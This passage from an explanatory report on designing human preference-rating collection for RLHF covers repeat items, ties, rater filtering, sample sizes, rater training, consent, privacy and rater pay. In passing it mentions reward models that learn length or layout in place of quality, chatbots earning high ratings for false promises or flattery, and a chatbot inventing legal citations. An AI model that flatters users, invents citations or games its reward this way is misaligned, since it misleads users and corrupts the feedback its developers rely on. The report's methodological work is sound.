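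| Interviews | Dozens to thousands | Days to weeks | $3.50 to $28 each with an AI interviewer | Reasons, exceptions and unexpected concerns | Criteria or principles |
| Deliberative panels | Dozens of proposals | Often months | £150,000 to £750,000 for a citizens' assembly | Rules that affect many people | Principles |

Ratings have a clear advantage for comparing thousands of answers, but a much smaller one for decisions that a developer makes only a few times a year, such as how warm its chatbot should be. The $75,000 in participants' pay for a month-long trial is only 15% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as the price of a small ratings contract. Delay is a bigger obstacle than money, because by the time a four-week trial finished, the developer would already have received most of the contract's six weekly batches and might have moved on to a different model.

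## Rules for collecting the data

Many problems with preference ratings are cheap to detect if a developer plans for them, and very hard to detect afterwards. If nobody rates the same pair of answers twice, for example, no later analysis can show how often people change their minds. The table lists rules for collecting ratings, the failure that each one addresses, and whether anyone has tested it:

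| Rule | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items | Answers from people with no stable preference | Tested as a way to find the problem; only proposed as a way to train a better chatbot |
| Vary the wording | Answers that depend on phrasing | Tested on a few prompts; only proposed as a routine check |
| Show each answer first half the time | Favouring an answer because of its position | Tested; studies have found the bias, and balancing the order cancels it on average |
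| Allow ties and "no opinion" | Forced answers | Tested in surveys; only proposed as a way to improve training |
| Record strength of preference | Narrow wins that look like clear ones | Tested, with little benefit for training |
| Ask about separate qualities | People who understand "helpful" differently | Only proposed |
| Collect reasons and specific requests | Reward models that learn length or layout instead | Tested for correcting answers, with mixed results for training |
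| Ask again after the consequences | High ratings for false promises | Tested on imaginary purchases |
| Give raters lasting anonymous identifiers | False confidence in results from a few busy raters | Tested in simulations |
| Tell raters what the AI can do | Ratings based on wrong beliefs about its abilities | Only proposed, though experiments show that beliefs affect ratings |

### Designing the questions

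Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five people give 2,000 ratings each at 50 cents a rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, which raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency, which seems too few. Suppose a typical rater makes the same choice twice 68% of the time, as people did with answers to their own ChatGPT questions. A developer that dropped everyone who made the same choice on ten or fewer of 20 repeats would lose about 7% of typical raters but keep 41% of people who choose at random. With 100 repeats each, as in the $250 example, dropping everyone who made the same choice on fewer than 60 would reduce both error rates to about 3%.

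Half of the repeated pairs should appear in the opposite order. Otherwise, a rater who always clicks the left answer will look perfectly consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing the effect of wording by writing a second version of 10–15% of the items. The two versions have to ask for the same thing. A rater can reasonably give different answers to "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second also asks about completeness. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is debatable, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

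The form should also let raters decline to choose. When comparing two letters to a landlord, a rater could select "about the same" if the letters are equally good, "no opinion" if they don't care which is better, or "can't judge" if they don't know the law. A developer can then train on the ties, discard the "no opinion" answers, and send the legal question to a lawyer. If raters lose pay for choosing these options, they will guess instead.

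Suppose 40 of 100 raters pick letter A, 20 pick letter B and 40 call it a tie. If the form forces the last 40 to choose and they split evenly, A wins 60–40 and the gap in scores is log(60/40) = 0.41. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, gives ties their own probability:

P(tie) = ν × √(P(A) × P(B)),

where ν measures how readily people call a tie. The gap is then log(40/20) = 0.69, and ν is 0.4 / √(0.4 × 0.2) = 1.41. The forced choice understates how clearly people with a preference favour A, and it hides the fact that 40% had none.

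Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this extension in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study that helps in choosing between comparisons and scores. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by scoring each one from 1 to 5 and comparing pairs. The experts agreed more closely on the paintings' order when comparing them (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when scoring them (0.697). The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. But comparisons could not show how good a painting was, so the researchers set the scale using scores on which the experts agreed.

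Comparisons had no such clear advantage when graduate students judged chatbot answers in both formats, and experts on painting probably hold firmer opinions than most raters. A few scores are worth collecting alongside comparisons, because choosing the better of two letters doesn't show whether either is good.

Asking about separate qualities can make a score easier to interpret. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, instructs raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety or ethics. A clear guide to breaking into a landlord's office could therefore earn full marks. The score is useful alongside a separate safety score, but a developer could not present it as what raters wanted, because it leaves out part of what they cared about. Separate scores may also overlap, as they did in PRISM.

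A follow-up question should arrive when the user is likely to know the result, which may be minutes later for a piece of code and weeks later for a deposit. The people who reply may be unusual. Suppose 60% of tenants get their deposits back, and half of them answer the follow-up, while only a quarter of the others do. The developer will see a success rate of

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 75%.

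Paying everyone to reply, whatever happened, would reduce this error.

### Deciding which answers to keep

Ghafouri and colleagues propose treating responses differently according to what probably produced them:

| Response | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Very different scores for the same routine reply | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The answer changes with the wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
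| Confusion or inattention | A high score for a reply that plainly failed | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Similar answers across times and wordings | Train on it, and represent disagreement between people |

To give some ratings less weight, a developer multiplies each one's contribution to the training loss:

total loss = Σ (weight × loss for that rating).

A rating with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much in training the reward model as a rating with a weight of 1, and a rating with a weight of 0 does not count.

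The scheme is sensible, but nobody has shown that it produces a better reward model. It is also hard to apply, because it is rarely possible to tell from one odd answer what caused it.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can also remove opinions along with noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were more lenient, so a filter would mostly remove lenient people. Demographic traits barely predicted consistency, so a developer could check that its filtered pool still had the right mix of ages and ethnic groups without noticing that the mix of opinions had changed.

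A cutoff is especially likely to remove people with mixed feelings. Suppose 20% of raters have been both tenants and landlords, and their views on how hard a chatbot should push depend on small details. If the cutoff keeps half of this group and 90% of everyone else, the group's share falls from 20% to 12%. The remaining data will look cleaner, partly because half of the raters who saw both sides were removed.

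It is safer to test attention on items with an obvious answer, such as a reply that only repeats the question, and not on controversial ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using these clear items to learn how much attentive people's scores normally vary before setting a cutoff. If someone picks A once and B once on a difficult question, the developer can train on both answers, which brings the scores for A and B closer together. The developer should also publish results with and without the filter, and should never drop people just for disagreeing with the majority.

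### More prompts or more raters

A developer that can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one on each of 1,000 prompts, or 100 on each of ten prompts. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to know.

Suppose it wants the average difference between two chatbots' scores out of 100. Some prompts suit one chatbot better, some raters consistently lean towards one, and every rating contains random error. If these three sources have variances of 400, 100 and 1,600, then

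variance of the average = 400/prompts + 100/raters + 1,600/ratings.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average, is the square root of this:

| Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Different raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 2.5 points |

Adding prompts or people improves the estimate, but one rating per prompt cannot show how opinion is split on a given prompt. A developer that wants to know whether people disagree about blunt legal advice needs many ratings of the same answer. If opinion is evenly split, ten raters give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and 100 raters give one of about ten.

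Studies of whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for machine translation, rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. Its data had only three ratings per item, so it could not test large groups of raters.

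*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) used simulations based on real ratings of offensive and toxic comments, and found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. A test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to compare two models by how far their scores were from people's average scores. For this measure, extra raters per item helped more than extra items. Extra items helped more when the researchers only counted how many items each model won, because a small error in an average often leaves the winner unchanged.

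These simulations treated every rating as independent, although real raters usually judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. They simulated a good model and a worse one, with 30% of the worse model's responses randomised, and asked how many ratings it took to tell them apart.

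In a dataset of toxic comments, comparing the models' accuracy required 500 ratings, but this rose to 2,500 when the researchers accounted for raters who had judged the same batch of comments. For average error, this adjustment raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 1,000 and the best number of raters per comment from nine to 20. For accuracy, which depends only on the most common answer, one rating per comment remained best. These numbers are rough because the researchers tried many group sizes and reported the one with the strongest result.

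All three studies concern evaluation. For training, it may be better to rate more prompts. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld that recommends labelling more training items once each rather than relabelling the same ones. A developer collecting 10,000 ratings could, for example, have one person rate each of 8,000 prompts and 50 people rate each of another 40. The large set would train the reward model and the small one would show where people disagree, though this split is only a proposal.

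### Reporting who the raters are

An analyst needs to know which ratings came from the same person. In the first row of the standard-error table, ten people supplied 1,000 ratings. An analyst who assumed that each rating came from a different person would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points instead of the correct 3.5. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations usually lack lasting rater identifiers. The identifier can be a random code, with the person's name and contact details kept in a separate, restricted file.

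A developer should also report how many people took part, how it recruited and paid them, which languages they spoke, whom it excluded, and how many ratings the most active raters gave. It should include the exact instructions, since a "helpfulness" score means something different when raters had to ignore safety.

The raters should resemble the people the chatbot affects. Suppose half the users of a housing chatbot are tenants, but tenants make up only 10% of the raters. The developer can count tenants' ratings more heavily, but 1,000 ratings will then be about as precise as 360 from a balanced pool. Recruiting more tenants would be better, and weighting can't represent a group that has no raters. Landlords receive the chatbot's letters even if they never use it, so the developer should recruit some of them as well.

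### Training raters

RLHF algorithms rely on assumptions about how raters choose, and those assumptions may be wrong. Suppose one person buys a lottery ticket and wins, while another sensibly keeps their money. A rater who judges by results will prefer the first person's actions, and a rater who judges by the quality of decisions will prefer the second's. An algorithm that assumes raters judge one way will learn the wrong preferences from a rater who judges the other way.

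Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the raters to suit the algorithm. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then chose between pairs of routes. The researchers tried to make some participants judge by the points earned on the route and others by how close the driver's decisions came to the best available:

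| Method | People per group | Judging by points | Judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each route | 39 to 43 | Worked | Worked |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Worked | Worked |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | 10 | Worked | No clear effect |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small effect | Smaller effect, not significant |

The last method replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game that involved chance, another question, designed to encourage a different approach, moved people significantly towards judging paths by the decisions made. Developers should therefore test a new question before relying on it.

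The researchers also checked whether an algorithm could recover the game's scoring rules from people's choices. Most of the methods helped. But the algorithm did worse with people who had learned to judge by points and played the same game than with untrained people. The trained people's choices fitted the algorithm's assumptions better, so a closer fit does not guarantee a better result.

In the game, the researchers knew the real scoring rules, so they could tell improvement from mere obedience. A chatbot developer has no such rules to check ratings against. Asking raters which letter is more likely to recover the deposit clarifies the question, and they can still disagree with the developer about the answer. But if the developer tells them that a good letter is always firm, their ratings show only that they followed instructions. Both instructions would make raters agree more, so higher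 agreement doesn't show whether an instruction clarified the question or supplied the answer.

A developer could test an instruction by giving it to a random half of the raters and comparing both groups' choices with evidence the instruction could not affect, such as which letters asking for a deposit back succeeded. If the instructed raters predict those results better, the instruction has improved the measurement. For questions of taste, such evidence may not exist, so developers have more reason to keep the instructions neutral.

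Raters also need to know whose preferences to report. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their choices when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A rater might like a flattering answer but mark it down because she doesn't want chatbots to flatter people. Both judgments are useful, so the form should have a separate question for each.

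#### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Dandekar and colleagues tried to change what raters believed about a self-driving car by showing one group a video of it obeying the rules and another a video of it drifting and crashing. A third group saw no introductory video. Everyone then watched pairs of driving videos and chose one from each pair. People who had seen the crash preferred more cautious driving than people who had seen the safe car. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would give the more cautious answers about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no introductory video.

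The result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers analysed only 138 of 259 participants and used only the answers given with extremely high confidence. It also doesn't show that correcting raters' beliefs makes their ratings better.

In their computer simulations, an agent usually performed better when its raters had accurate beliefs about it, but not always. Simulated raters judged routes for an agent that sometimes moved at random near a cliff. When half of its moves were random, its average score was higher if the raters knew this (−7.4) than if they assumed it was perfect (−8.5). But when only 10% were random, its score was higher if the raters wrongly assumed it was perfect (3.1) than if they knew about the random moves (1.5).

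Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them its latest behaviour. This advice seems reasonable for chatbots too, because a rater who thinks a chatbot can look up the law may trust a citation it invented. However, one memorable failure could make raters too cautious. A random sample of recent answers, with the mistakes marked, would give them a fairer picture.

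### Consent, privacy and health data

Hindsight ratings, interviews and wellbeing measures require a developer to contact the same person again and link her answers. For a tenant in a dispute with her landlord, the linked record could contain details of the dispute, her street and her score on a depression questionnaire. Removing her name would not make her anonymous, because her landlord could probably recognise her from the dispute.

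The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data about health, including mental health, as a special category. An organisation needs a specific legal ground to use it, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. In the United States, the main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't protect what someone tells a chatbot company. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers a wider range of businesses. Data about loneliness and life satisfaction may fall outside some legal definitions of health data, but developers would be wise to protect it in the same way.

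People should be able to consent separately to the study, to later contact, to publication and to the use of their data for training. The tenant may want to help researchers understand loneliness without letting a company train on her conversations. Raters should also know that some questions will repeat, even if they don't know which ones.

Where an organisation relies on consent, the GDPR requires it to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting the data from a dataset. A developer can reduce the problem by training only after a withdrawal period has ended and by recording which data went into which model. It should also tell people plainly what withdrawal can no longer undo.

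A chatbot's ordinary settings do not provide this kind of consent. Under its late 2025 policies, OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users turned this off. Anthropic had begun asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats, and kept the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default. OpenAI also said that if someone who had opted out clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it might train on the whole conversation. A tenant who clicked thumbs-down only to report a badly written letter could therefore be sharing everything she had said earlier in the chat. These policies change, so a study should keep a copy of the terms its participants saw.

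Universities normally require an ethics board to review research on people, but a company that experiments on its own users often faces no such requirement. In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds to see whether it affected what they posted. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the study, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment. A company that randomly assigns people to a flattering or distant chatbot for a month should get an independent review even if the law doesn't require one. The reviewers should ask what would make the company stop the trial early and who would respond if a participant reported suicidal thoughts.

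### Pay and distressing material

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for how raters' condition affects their ratings. It cites investigations by TIME and CBS News into AI work in Kenya. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in 2023 that OpenAI had used workers there who earned less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. They labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that software could learn to detect such text. People who rate a chatbot's answers for safety may have to read similar material.

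How a developer pays raters also affects the quality of their ratings. At 50 cents an item, a rater who spends two minutes on each item earns $15 an hour, while one who spends five minutes checking a legal letter earns $6 an hour. Paying by the hour removes this reason to rush. Developers can still look for people who answer implausibly fast, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

Raters should know what kind of material to expect, and should be able to skip a subject without losing pay. They may also need counselling and limits on how much disturbing material they see each day. Skipping changes who rates the worst material, so the developer should report how often it happens. The developer should also use other items to test raters' consistency, so that no one has to read a description of abuse twice for that purpose.
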